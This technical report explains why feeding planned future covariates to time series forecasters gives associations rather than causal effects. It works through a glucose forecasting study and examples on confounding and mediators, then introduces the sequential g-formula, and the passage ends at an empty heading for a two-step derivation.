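# What-if forecasts with planned covariates and the sequential g-formula

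## Forecasters that accept future covariates

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive times, such as a shop's daily sales, a river's hourly flow, or a person's blood sugar every five minutes. A forecaster predicts the next values from this record. Many forecasters also accept covariates, which are other series that may carry information about the one of interest, and some accept future covariate values as well as past ones. Users can then enter hypothetical future values, such as a lower price or a higher dose, and get a forecast. Planners call this scenario analysis, or what-if forecasting.

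*SSM-CGM* (Isaac, Collin and Patel, 2025) describes a model built to forecast glucose under what-if scenarios, such as a person with diabetes exercising over the next hour. The data came from 741 people, who each wore a glucose sensor and a wristband for eight to ten days, with readings every five minutes. The model takes up to 48 hours of past readings and forecasts glucose at five-minute steps for the next hour. It also takes heart rate, breathing rate and other wristband signals for that hour, as stand-ins for planned activity. To test a what-if scenario, Isaac and colleagues raised a person's heart rate input over the hour to two standard deviations above that person's mean, about 107 beats per minute, and compared the forecasts. The largest change in forecast glucose averaged −5.0 mg/dL. Raising breathing rate in the same way gave +1.2 mg/dL. For comparison, the model's mean absolute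 error was 5.4 mg/dL with 48 hours of history.

Whether the −5.0 describes what would happen to people who raised their heart rate depends on how the model works and where its data came from.

### What goes in and what comes out

The same symbols serve for glucose, sales or anything else.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the glucose case |
|---|---|---|
| $Y_s$ | the outcome at step $s$ | glucose |
| $A_s$ | the planned covariate | heart rate |
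| $L_s$ | the other time-varying covariates | breathing rate, steps, stress score |
| $H_t$ | the history: everything on record up to time $t$ | the last 48 hours of all these series |
| $h$ | the forecast horizon | 12 steps |
| $a = (a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+h})$ | the planned path, or plan | 107 beats per minute at all 12 steps |

Within each step, $A_s$ comes first, then $L_s$ and $Y_s$. Heart rate can therefore affect glucose in the same step, but glucose can affect heart rate only from the next step on.

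A forecaster with future covariates aims at the distribution

$$p(Y_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t,\; A_{t+1:t+h} = a),$$

the spread of future outcomes given the history and given that the covariate takes the path $a$. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, write their model's target in this form and give as examples of future-known inputs "calendar features or scheduled interventions". Those are very different things. Nobody chooses whether tomorrow is a Tuesday, but somebody does choose whether tomorrow has a discount.

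A known-future covariate is one whose future values the user supplies, while a past-only covariate has values only up to the forecast date. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced a neural forecaster with this split in its architecture. Its "known" inputs, such as the day of the week, run to the end of the horizon, and its "observed" inputs, such as foot traffic in a shop, end with the history. Fixed traits, such as the shop's location, enter separately. Newer models implement the split by hiding the unknown future values. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon forecaster of the same name that reads every series over both history and horizon, fills unknown future values with zeros and flags them as missing.

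Heart rate could go into either slot, and the choice changes the question. If the model sees only past heart rate, its forecast averages over everything the heart rate might do next:

$$p(Y_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t) = \int p(Y_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t, A_{t+1:t+h} = a)\; p(a \mid H_t)\, da.$$

Moving heart rate to the known-future slot replaces that average with a single path. Only a covariate in this slot can carry a plan.

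The future-covariate input accepts any numbers. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, Google's announcement of its latest forecaster, list weather forecasts among the future covariates a user may enter. Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Time*, say their model TabPFN-TS cannot take covariates that are unknown in advance, and give weather as their example. Estimated covariates can make forecasts worse. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, gave pretrained models the models' own median forecasts of the covariates on three real tasks, and the loss rose while the prediction intervals contained fewer of the actual outcomes. Planned values pose a different problem, because they may be exact and still differ in kind from the recorded values.

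### How the models learn

Training does not require an experiment. A program cuts a recorded series at some time $t$, gives the model all the data before the cut and the known-future covariates after it, and compares the model's forecast with the outcomes that followed. It repeats this for many series and cuts, adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the error.

Most of these models output quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome stays below nine times in ten. The error measure that goes with quantiles is the pinball loss, which for an outcome $y$ and a forecast $\hat y$ of the $q$-th quantile is

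$$\ell_q(y, \hat y) = q\,\max(y - \hat y, 0) + (1-q)\,\max(\hat y - y, 0).$$

At $q = 0.9$, the loss is 9 for an outcome ten units above the forecast and 1 for an outcome ten units below it, so the best forecast is toward the high end of the likely outcomes. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $\hat y$ is $F(\hat y) - q$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the outcome given the model's inputs. The expected loss is therefore smallest where $F(\hat y) = q$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training moves the forecasts toward the quantiles of the distribution above in the recorded data, that is, among cases where the history was $H_t$ and the covariate then happened to follow the path $a$.

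Something caused the recorded covariate to follow the path it did. In the glucose data, the future input was the heart rate that the wristband recorded during the forecast hour, and a flight of stairs, a quarrel or a fever could have caused it. The dataset has no meal records, so Isaac and colleagues trained a second model to detect meals from the shape of the glucose curve. A meal flag in the forecast hour therefore carries information about the glucose values to be predicted, which improves accuracy but makes the flag a poor input for planning.

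The models fall into two groups by the data they learn from. The Temporal Fusion Transformer and its relatives learn from one dataset for one task. SSM-CGM belongs to this group. It keeps the Temporal Fusion Transformer's input scheme and replaces the layers that process the order of events. It learned what it encodes about heart rate and glucose from the 741 people in its dataset.

Pretrained forecasters, also called time series foundation models, train once on a large, mixed collection of data and then forecast new series without retraining. Early ones mostly read a single series, as Choi and colleagues note, and covariates came later. Google's TimesFM was limited to one series up to version 2.5 (September 2025). TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points, takes past-only and known-future covariates directly. TiRex-2 also takes both kinds,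 using a recurrent network of about 82 million parameters. TabPFN-TS turns each time step into a row of a table, with columns for the date and any covariates, and gives the table to a general model for tabular data. It takes only known-future covariates because it cannot use a column that is blank over the forecast horizon. *TabPFN-3* (2026) introduces a newer version whose time series training used only synthetic data. New model families that accept both kinds of covariate as standard continue to appear, including *Timestral* (2026), whose largest version has 209 million parameters.

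A pretrained model is usually not trained on data from the user's shop or patient. Chronos-2 infers how the covariate and the outcome move together from the history it receives at forecast time, which is called in-context learning. Some of its synthetic training data come from random causal graphs, but the training task is still to predict what came next. Most of the evidence about this particular covariate therefore comes from the user's own record, which usually doesn't include an experiment.

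Covariates improve forecasts. On 28 benchmark tasks with known-future covariates, TabPFN-TS beat pretrained models that could not read them. However, such tests score models only on covariate paths that occurred. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of existing benchmarks in *WhatIf-Bench*. They built their own benchmark from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, where they can set the covariates and know the exact effect.

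### Who asks what-if questions

Users everywhere compare plans by entering each one and subtracting the forecasts. In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) lists price schedules, dosing plans and actuator settings (the positions of valves, heaters or motors in a plant) as typical inputs, and observes that users read the difference between two forecasts as the effect of the plan. Google illustrates TimesFM-3 with a chain of shops planning next month's ice cream promotions. Given the schedule, the model forecasts a rise in sales of about 20% on each promotion day. Lim and colleagues had clinicians and their treatment plans in mind as well as retailers. A health department does the same thing, with more at stake, when it forecasts hospital admissions and then asks about a month of closed schools.

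In the promotion example, if the chain has always run promotions on hot weekends, part of the 20% is due to the heat, so a promotion on a cold Tuesday will have a smaller effect than forecast.

### Seeing and setting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses a barometer to show that one event can predict another without causing it. A drop in air pressure makes the mercury fall and soon afterwards brings a storm. Suppose that pressure drops on 20% of days, that the mercury is low on exactly those days, and that storms come on 70% of them and 5% of the others. Someone who *sees* low mercury should expect a storm with probability 0.70. Someone who *sets* the mercury low, by sucking it down the tube on a day picked at random, should expect one with probability $0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.18$, the overall storm rate. A forecaster trained on weather records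 would learn the 0.70, which is the correct probability of a storm given an observed low reading.

Causal graphs show this difference. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. The barometer's graph is mercury ← pressure → storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes intervening on a variable as fixing its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into the variable. Intervening on the mercury removes the arrow from pressure, so nothing connects the mercury to the storm.

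A **confounder** is a common cause of the planned covariate and the outcome, as pressure is in the barometer example. In the glucose data, stress at step $s-1$, $L_{s-1}$, can raise both heart rate and glucose at step $s$, so it may confound $A_s$ and $Y_s$.

A **back-door path** is a route between the covariate and the outcome that begins with an arrow *into* the covariate, such as $A_s \leftarrow L_{s-1} \rightarrow Y_s$. It creates an association that is not an effect of the covariate on the outcome. Comparing only cases with the same value of $L_{s-1}$ blocks this path, but the confounder must be recorded. The glucose dataset does not record insulin doses, which lower glucose and may also lead people to put off exercise.

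A **mediator** is a variable on a causal path from the covariate to the outcome. If exercise lowers glucose now, and lower glucose now leads to lower glucose in five minutes, then $A_{t+1} \rightarrow Y_{t+1} \rightarrow Y_{t+2}$ is part of the effect of exercise on $Y_{t+2}$, and holding $Y_{t+1}$ fixed would remove that part.

Plans that run over several steps are hard because the same variable can mediate the effect of one step and confound the effect of the next. For example, a cyclist who sees a low reading at step $t+1$ stops pedalling, so $Y_{t+1}$ also has an arrow into $A_{t+2}$. Adjusting for $Y_{t+1}$ in the ordinary way blocks part of the effect of $A_{t+1}$, and ignoring it leaves the effect of $A_{t+2}$ confounded.

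### Outcomes under a plan

Two notations express what the person with the sensor wants to know. The first is the **potential outcome** $Y_s(a)$, which is the glucose that would occur at step $s$ if the plan $a$ were in force. Each plan has its own potential outcome, and the record can show at most one of them for any person and hour. Miguel Hernán and James Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), illustrate this with an invented family of twenty Greek gods and heart transplants. Ten would die with the transplant and ten without it, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Under suitable conditions we can learn the averages from data, but in general we cannot learn which individuals the transplant would kill or save. Likewise, a what-if forecast for one person can at best describe what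 would happen across people who share that person's recorded history.

The second notation is the **do-operator**, which marks a value as set by intervention. In the barometer example $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{mercury low}) = 0.70$ and $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{mercury low})) = 0.18$. For a plan, the two notations name the same distribution:

$$p(Y_{t+1:t+h}(a) \mid H_t) = p(Y_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t,\; do(A_{t+1:t+h} = a)).$$

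This differs from the distribution that a forecaster learns, which has no *do*. Isaac and colleagues write their what-if question with the *do* and cite the sequential g-formula, which Robins published in 1986. The formula recovers the outcome under a plan from recorded data when certain assumptions hold. Isaac and colleagues then feed the whole plan to the forecaster in a single pass, a step they call "equivalent in principle" to the formula. Bai tested four pretrained forecasters on simulated systems with known effects and found that their answers followed the association instead of the effects. This disagreement raises two questions. The first is what must be true of how a record came about for it to determine the outcome under a plan. The second is what more must be true for a model that only conditions on the plan to return that outcome.

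## The what-if question as a do-expression

In the notation introduced above, the what-if question about a planned path is

$$p(Y_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t,\; do(A_{t+1:t+h} = a)).$$

An **estimand** is the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. Two people can type the same plan into the same forecaster and want different estimands. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, say that an estimand for a medical what-if prediction must specify the population, the moment of use, the intervention options, the outcome and horizon, and the predictors. Most of these correspond to a part of the do-expression.

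### The parts of the expression

The *do* sets only $A$. If the plan sets someone's heart rate to 107, their breathing, stress score and glucose can all still change.

The intervention sets $A$ from $t+1$ onward. Earlier values of $A$ belong to the history and stay as recorded. In *DoFlow*, Wu, Xie and Qiu (2025) build a forecaster for such questions and also intervene only in the forecast window. With no intervention, their expression reduces to the ordinary forecast.

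A plan must also cover the whole forecast period. If a shop plans a one-week discount and wants a sales forecast for a month, it has to specify the price for the other three weeks. Luijken and colleagues illustrate this with a prediction, made at the start of labour, of the risk of serious harm to mother or child within 72 hours. The risk under "vaginal delivery" depends on whether it means no caesarean at any point, or no caesarean now but a later one if the doctors would usually perform it.

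Because the answer describes everyone with the same history, Luijken and colleagues call such a prediction "individualized" rather than individual. A longer history defines a smaller group, so a model that uses 12 hours of glucose data and one that uses 48 hours have different estimands, and both can be right.

The term to the left of the bar is the whole path of $h$ future outcomes. Users often need less, such as the distribution at one step or the mean at each step. Answering a question about several steps together requires the joint distribution of the path. Suppose that under some plan glucose has a 10% chance of falling below 70 mg/dL at each of two steps. The chance of at least one low reading is 10% if the lows always coincide and 20% if they never do, but the forecast for each step is the same in both cases. A forecaster that outputs separate quantiles for each step therefore cannot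 determine this chance.

To compare plan $a$ with plan $a'$, a user subtracts one summary from the other, usually the means:

$$\Delta_s = E[Y_s \mid H_t, do(A_{t+1:t+h} = a)] - E[Y_s \mid H_t, do(A_{t+1:t+h} = a')].$$

*Computationally and statistically efficient estimation of time-smoothed counterfactual curves* (2025) defines effects over time as a contrast between two curves of means. Both plans are part of the estimand, so "the effect of a price of 4 euros" is undefined without a second price to compare it with. Quantiles can be subtracted too, but the difference between two 0.9 quantiles is generally not the 0.9 quantile of the difference.

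### Ordinary forecasts and population averages

An ordinary forecast, $p(Y_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t)$, assumes that people keep acting as they did in the record. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) describes a pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues examined in 2015. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Its forecasts were accurate under that policy but would have been dangerous for deciding whom to send home.

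Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies*, estimated the size of this problem for HIV. They trained a model to predict death within five years from the records of US veterans, some of whom started antiretroviral therapy during those years. They then simulated 6,707 veterans under three strategies: treat at once, treat when the immune system weakens past a threshold, and never treat. The model's predicted risks were too high under the first two strategies and too low under the third. A check on how well the model ranked patients would have missed these errors, because the probability that it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived was 0.71 in the original data and 0.70 to 0.73 in the simulations.

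A forecast that also conditions on the path, $p(Y_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t, A_{t+1:t+h} = a)$, still describes cases in which the path arose from its usual causes, as with the barometer.

A population average drops the history:

$$p(Y_{t+1:t+h} \mid do(A_{t+1:t+h} = a)) = \int p(Y_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t = \eta,\; do(A_{t+1:t+h} = a))\; p(\eta)\, d\eta.$$

If a brisk walk lowers glucose by 12 mg/dL in the quarter of people whose glucose is rising and by 2 mg/dL in everyone else, the population average is a fall of 4.5 mg/dL, which describes neither group. But an average suits a decision that covers everyone at once. Forastiere, Li and Baccini (2024), in *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions*, define the future effect of a public health policy, such as closing schools in an epidemic, as an average over a fixed set of places.

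### What would have happened

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the *do* notation, sorts questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining that the past had gone differently). The what-if query is on the second level. On the third is a question about a series whose outcome is already known. Wu and colleagues write it as

$$p(Y_{t+1:t+h}(a) \mid H_t,\; A_{t+1:t+h},\; Y_{t+1:t+h}),$$

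in this report's symbols and leaving out the other covariates. What actually happened in the forecast window is now among the conditions.

Suppose that without exercise someone's glucose an hour from now will be 140 plus a random term with mean zero, and that cycling lowers it by 10. Before the hour, the mean forecast under cycling is 130. The person stays at home and the reading turns out to be 170, so the random term was +30. If the random term would have been the same had they cycled, the reading would have been 160. The effect of cycling is −10 in both calculations, but the predicted levels under cycling differ by 30.

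*DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) builds the difference between interventional and counterfactual targets into a simulator of time series with known effects. For an interventional target, the simulator draws new noise for the series under the plan, so that series differs from the observed one from the first step. For a counterfactual target, it reuses the noise of the observed series, so the two are identical until the intervention begins and any later gap is the intervention's effect. DoFlow has to recover the noise from data, which it does with a function that turns random noise into outcomes and can also be run backwards. Running the function backwards on the observed path gives the noise behind each reading, and running it forwards with that noise and the planned values gives the counterfactual path.

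Even a randomised experiment cannot show that the +30 would also have applied under cycling. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, use this limit to classify estimands. Randomisation can answer second-level questions, which need only the distribution of outcomes under each plan separately. Third-level questions are about how one series' outcomes under two plans are related, and they need further assumptions. Suppose that promotions A and B each sell 100 or 120 tubs of ice cream with equal probability. The difference in means is zero. The probability that B would outsell A in a given week is 0 if their outcomes always match and one half if they are always opposite, and no trial of the two promotions can distinguish these cases. The joint distribution of outcomes over the steps of one plan is still on the second level.

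A unit's noise can also persist over time. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Counterfactuals for the Future*, consider units whose random terms have a stable, unit-specific part, which makes a "forward-looking" counterfactual meaningful. They show that a mismatch between this approach and the interventional one can lead to counterintuitive treatment choices. Conditioning on $H_t$ partly accounts for persistent noise, because past readings carry information about it.

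Much of the literature nevertheless calls the second-level query "counterfactual". Isaac and colleagues do so for glucose forecasts of an hour that has not happened yet. The habit comes partly from work on potential outcomes, where Schulam and Saria call all the outcomes $Y(a)$ "counterfactuals", including the one that will actually occur. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) calls a potential outcome counterfactual only once the person has received a different treatment. The word fits the training data better than the forecast, since most people in the record did not follow the plan and their outcomes under it are missing. Boyer (2023), in *New approaches to factual and counterfactual prediction modeling*, identifies these missing outcomes as the main difficulty in what he calls counterfactual prediction.

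Luijken and colleagues prefer the term "prediction under interventions" because the outcomes are still in the future. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) reserves "interventional" for a population average and "counterfactual" for one individual's alternative past, which leaves no name for a forecast given a history. The formula is a better guide than the label. If it conditions on the observed future, the question is a strict counterfactual.

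### Fixed plans, rules and shifts

A **fixed plan** is a list of numbers chosen at time $t$, such as 107 beats per minute for twelve steps. A **rule** instead sets each value from what has happened so far:

$$A_s = g_s(H_{s-1}), \qquad s = t+1, \dots, t+h.$$

The medical literature calls these static and dynamic regimes. One of Dickerman and colleagues' strategies is the rule to start therapy once the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, falls below 350 or the patient develops AIDS. Luijken and colleagues' rule is to perform a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate is abnormal. Rules can also be random, as when a programme offers treatment by lottery.

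Many real plans are rules, even when people write them down as schedules. For example, a shop might end a promotion when the freezer is empty. A forecaster's future-covariate input cannot represent such a rule, because it takes numbers and nobody knows at time $t$ whether the freezer will be empty on day five. Evaluating a rule requires simulating one step at a time and computing $A_s$ from the simulated history.

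A **shift intervention** changes the covariate by a set amount from the value it would otherwise take. *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2020) motivates shifts with an exercise example. It is hard to imagine a policy that makes everybody exercise for exactly 30 minutes, but a policy could add ten minutes to whatever people do. The paper defines the shift from the **natural value**, the value the covariate would take at step $s$ if the intervention had run up to the previous step and then stopped. The shift adds $\delta$ to the natural value if the total stays within the range possible for that person, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The paper also describes a threshold policy, which raises people below 30 minutes to 30 and leaves the rest as they are.

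When a shift applies over several steps, the natural value at each step depends on the earlier shifts. Suppose that heart rate follows $A_s = 70 + 0.5\,(A_{s-1} - 70)$, ignoring noise, and is now 80. Without a shift, it goes to 75 and then to 72.5. A shift of +10 at each step turns the 75 into 85. The next natural value is then 77.5, which the shift raises to 87.5. A user who instead adds 10 to each value in the unshifted forecast enters a fixed plan of 85 and 82.5, which is milder than the shift.

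Some plans depend on several natural treatment values. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values*, give the example of delaying a vaccine booster by one period. The policy gives no booster in period one, then gives in period two whatever the person would have had in period one. The modified history doesn't show who would have had a booster in period one, so we have to record the natural value separately. The paper uses the same construction to estimate the effect of withholding higher-risk pain treatment in the first month when it would naturally be indicated, among 12,745 Medicaid patients with a narrowed lower spine.

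### Covariates that the plan leaves out

In the expression above, the other covariates, $L$, evolve as they would under the plan. A forecaster that takes $L$ as a known-future input instead requires future values of $L$, and the user can supply recorded, forecast or planned ones. Each of these choices replaces $do(A = a)$ with $do(A = a, L = \ell)$, provided that the model's response to $L$ is also causal.

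Let $A$ be advertising, $L$ shop visits and $Y$ sales, in arbitrary units, with

$$L = 0.5A + \varepsilon_L, \qquad Y = A + 2L + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where both noise terms have mean zero. One unit of advertising raises sales by 1 directly. It also raises visits by 0.5, which raises sales by another $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The total effect is therefore 2, and the effect with visits held fixed is 1. Suppose that advertising would ordinarily be 10, so that the forecast of visits is 5, that visits turned out to be 8, and that a planner considers an increase to 11. For the last row the planner also decides to limit visits to 4.

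| Treatment of visits | Visits at $A=10$ | Visits at $A=11$ | Mean sales at $A=10$ | Mean sales at $A=11$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolve under the plan | 5 | 5.5 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Held at the recorded value | 8 | 8 | 26 | 27 | 1 |
| Held at the forecast value | 5 | 5 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Planned too | 4 | 4 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

A planner who wants to know whether the advertising pays for itself needs the effect of 2. The effect of 1 is right for a different decision, for instance if a fire regulation caps the number of visitors. A plan can also change advertising and the visitor cap together. If advertising rises from 10 to 11 while the cap falls from 4 to 3, mean sales fall from 18 to 17.

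Recorded values exist only after the fact, so they are available in backtests but not in live planning. They also do not give the strict counterfactual. If visits were 8 at $A=10$, then $\varepsilon_L$ was 3, so visits would have been 8.5, not 8, with advertising at 11.

The three fixed rows show the same difference only because the equations are linear and have no interactions. If the sales equation also contained a term $0.3AL$, one more unit of advertising would raise sales by 2.2 with visits at 4, 2.5 at 5 and 3.4 at 8. Wu and Wang classify a related quantity, the **natural direct effect**, as third-level. It is the effect of raising $A$ while each series keeps the $L$ it would have had under the old plan, so it combines two worlds that cannot both occur.

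*Single-World Intervention Graphs for Defining, Identifying, and Communicating Estimands in Clinical Trials* (2022) covers the same choice in medicine, where an analyst may want the effect of a drug if a later event, such as a switch to another drug, never happened. Fixing the later event adds the assumption that no unrecorded variable causes both that event and the outcome. If one does, the approach fails even when the first drug is randomised.

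How to treat a covariate depends on its relation to the plan and the outcome. Calendar variables and weather are safe to supply because no price or dose changes them. In live use, the weather still has to be forecast, so a backtest that uses recorded weather will look too accurate. But a calendar flag that somebody chooses, such as a sale day, is a planned covariate.

Future values of mediators like shop visits are not safe to supply when the user wants the total effect. A model can use only their past values, or it can simulate them along with the outcome. Forastiere and colleagues find that projections of public health policies often leave out the policy's influence on the projected covariates. For example, closing schools in an epidemic changes the number of infected people, which may in turn change how carefully the public behaves.

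A covariate computed from the outcome is the worst case. Suppose that $Y = 2A + \varepsilon$, and that a program computes a flag $F = Y + u$ from the outcome, where $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are independent normal noise with the same variance and $A$ is randomised. The best forecast of $Y$ from both inputs is

$$E[Y \mid A, F] = 2A + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - 2A) = A + \tfrac{1}{2}F.$$

A user who raises $A$ by one unit and leaves the flag $F$ unchanged gets an estimated effect of 1, half the true value, even though $A$ has no confounders. Forecasts are more accurate with $F$ than without it, so accuracy tests favour the model that includes it.

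### The glucose study

Isaac and colleagues studied 741 people over 40, with a mean age of 60. Of these, 275 had normal glucose, 163 had prediabetes and 303 had type 2 diabetes, including 90 who took insulin. The researchers held out the last two hours of each person's data, one for validation and one for testing. Their model had a mean absolute error of 5.40 mg/dL, compared with 5.77 for a Temporal Fusion Transformer of about the same size with the same inputs.

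Each what-if plan in Isaac and colleagues' study is a fixed plan because it sets the covariate to a given level, although they call it a +2 SD perturbation, which sounds like a shift. For example, the plan would not change a heart rate that was already 107 beats per minute. They limited each plan to hours when such values are common. A heart rate of 107 was most common between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., and a breathing rate of 21 breaths per minute between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. The −5.0 mg/dL for heart rate is therefore mainly a daytime result and the +1.2 mg/dL for breathing rate mainly a night-time one, so the two should not be compared as if they came from the same hours.

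Both numbers are averages of each person's largest change within the hour. If those changes come at different minutes, their average is larger than the average change at any single minute. The effects also varied between people, and a person's heart rate effect was almost uncorrelated with their breathing effect (the correlation was 0.01). Heart rate effects were correlated with cardiovascular and blood sugar markers, and breathing effects with markers of body fat, inflammation and liver function.

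In the paper's do-expression, the *do* applies to all the planned future covariates. Each experiment raised either heart rate or breathing rate and kept the other at its recorded values, along with oxygen saturation, steps, stress score, calories burned, sleep stage, meal flags and the time of day. Each experiment therefore tested a joint plan for all these inputs, not a change to one input alone.

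Isaac and colleagues describe the daytime heart rate increases as consistent with physical activity. But the plan raised heart rate while keeping steps and calories as recorded, and a walk would have changed all three. Because the model also uses steps and calories, it can attribute part of the association between exercise and glucose to them, and the −5.0 is what remains for heart rate. It doesn't estimate the total effect of exercise, and it could be too small or too large. Isaac and colleagues list the restriction to single covariates as a limitation, since real behaviour changes several at once.

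The meal flags have the same fault as $F$, since they come from glucose. The meal detector was trained on data from 45 other people who had logged their meals. It found 80% of the meals in that data, and 72% of its detections were correct. Its network reads glucose both forwards and backwards in windows of 72 readings (six hours), which slide along the record one reading at a time. A step gets a flag if at least 77% of the windows that cover it indicate a meal at that step.

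Flags inside the forecast hour leak the values to be predicted, because every window that covers a step includes the glucose reading at that step. Isaac and colleagues describe no measure to hide that hour from the detector. In the middle of a recording, 72 windows vote on the first step of the forecast hour, and 60 of them extend past the end of it. Flags in the last six hours of the history are affected too, because some of the windows that cover them run into the forecast hour. The test hour is at the end of the recording, so its windows include no later readings, but they still include the hour itself.

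The leak makes the error of 5.40 look better than it would be in live use, where these flags would not be available. The Temporal Fusion Transformer received the same flags, so the leak distorts the comparison between the two models less than the error itself. Isaac and colleagues report that meal flags were among the inputs that helped the forecasts most. The what-if forecasts keep the recorded flag fixed while heart rate changes. Holding $F$ fixed in the same way halves the effect in the example above, but the size and direction of the distortion in a nonlinear model with a dozen inputs are unknown.

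A meal that someone announces before eating would be a proper planned covariate. Isaac and colleagues suggest scheduled meals, exercise and sleep as future inputs, because people can plan activities but not their minute-by-minute heart rate. They also suggest a model that forecasts the wearable signals together with glucose. Such a model could let steps, breathing and stress evolve under the plan, as $do(A_{t+1:t+h} = a)$ requires.

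## The sequential g-formula

The do-expression defines the forecast the user wants, but the data were recorded without anyone imposing the plan. In the 1980s James Robins, an American physician, worked out when the forecast can still be computed from such data. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace this work to an occupational health clinic that he helped to found at Yale. He testified in workers' compensation cases and regularly had to say whether chemicals at work had probably caused an illness or a death. Most biostatisticians of the time held that only randomised trials could show causation, but it would be unethical to expose workers to poisons for a trial.

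### Workers who stay

People who become ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to hazards at work. The workers with the most years of exposure are therefore those who were healthy enough to stay, which epidemiologists call the healthy worker survivor effect. Exposure can also make people ill enough to leave, so leaving is both an effect of earlier exposure and a cause of later exposure. Robins showed in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986) that the usual analyses may then underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for leaving.

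A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose half the workers in a factory are frail, but nobody records which ones. During the study, 40% of the frail workers and 10% of the others die. Dust doesn't affect anyone's risk of death, but it makes workers more likely to leave. A coin flip assigns each worker to start in a dusty or a clean job. In the dusty job, 20% of the frail workers and 80% of the others stay. In the clean job, 60% of the frail workers and 90% of the others stay. Everyone who stays works in dust from then on.

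| First job | Share who stay | Deaths among stayers | Deaths among leavers | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusty | 50% | 16% | 34% | 25% |
| Clean | 75% | 22% | 34% | 25% |

If an analyst ignores leaving, dust looks protective, because 20% of the workers with later exposure died, compared with 34% of those without it. Dust still looks protective if the analyst adjusts for leaving by comparing only workers who stayed. Among them, 16% of those who started in dust died, compared with 22% of those who started in the clean job. The dusty job drove out most of its frail workers, so those who stayed were sturdier. Staying is a common effect of dust and frailty, and among people with the same value of a common effect, its causes become associated.

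The correct comparison uses the death rates of both stayers and leavers, weighted by how many people stay and leave after each first job:

$$0.5 \times 0.16 + 0.5 \times 0.34 = 0.25, \qquad 0.75 \times 0.22 + 0.25 \times 0.34 = 0.25.$$

The effect of the first job is zero, as it should be. The g-formula repeats this kind of averaging at every step of a plan.

According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), Kalbfleisch and Prentice had already identified essentially the same problem in the analysis of survival times, and Robins solved it. When he reanalysed the records of copper smelter workers, he found that arsenic raised deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, effects that standard methods had missed.

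### The assumptions and the formula

Let $V_s = (L_s, Y_s)$ be the variables at step $s$ that the plan does not set, and let $V_s(a)$ be the values they would take under the plan $a$. These values depend on the plan only up to step $s$, if nobody reacts to a price or dose before it takes effect. The formula requires three assumptions.

Consistency links potential outcomes to recorded ones. If the recorded covariate matched the plan up to step $s$, then the recorded values at step $s$ are the values under the plan:

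$$A_{t+1:s} = a_{t+1:s} \;\Rightarrow\; V_s = V_s(a).$$

Sequential ignorability concerns why the covariate took the value it did. For every step $s$ in the horizon, among cases with the same history that have followed the plan so far,

$$\big(V_s(a), \dots, V_{t+h}(a)\big) \perp A_s \mid H_{s-1},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". The history may influence the covariate as strongly as it likes, but nothing else that also affects later outcomes may do so.

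Positivity requires that the record contain cases to learn from. For every history $H_{s-1}$ that can arise under the plan,

$$p(A_s = a_s \mid H_{s-1}) > 0,$$

with a density in place of the probability if the covariate is continuous.

Under these assumptions, the distribution of the outcomes under the plan is

$$p(Y_{t+1:t+h} = y \mid H_t, do(A_{t+1:t+h} = a)) = \sum_{l_{t+1:t+h}} \; \prod_{s=t+1}^{t+h} p(l_s, y_s \mid H_{s-1}, A_s = a_s).$$

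Inside the product, $H_{s-1}$ consists of the recorded history up to $t$, the plan's values after $t$, and the values of $l$ and $y$ at the steps already passed. To use the formula, we start from the recorded history, set the planned covariate to its first planned value, and find the probability of each possible result. We then repeat this from each result with the next planned value. Finally, we sum the probabilities of all paths of $L$ that lead to the same outcomes. If $L$ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

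Each factor conditions on the plan only up to its own step, unlike a forecaster that takes the whole plan as input. The formula does not include the probability that the covariate takes its planned value.

The right-hand side can be calculated from a record. According to the documentation of *gfoRmula*, a software package for such calculations, the result equals the outcome under the intervention only under assumptions that are untestable from the data, including that the record contains enough covariates to adjust for confounding.

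### Deriving the formula for two steps

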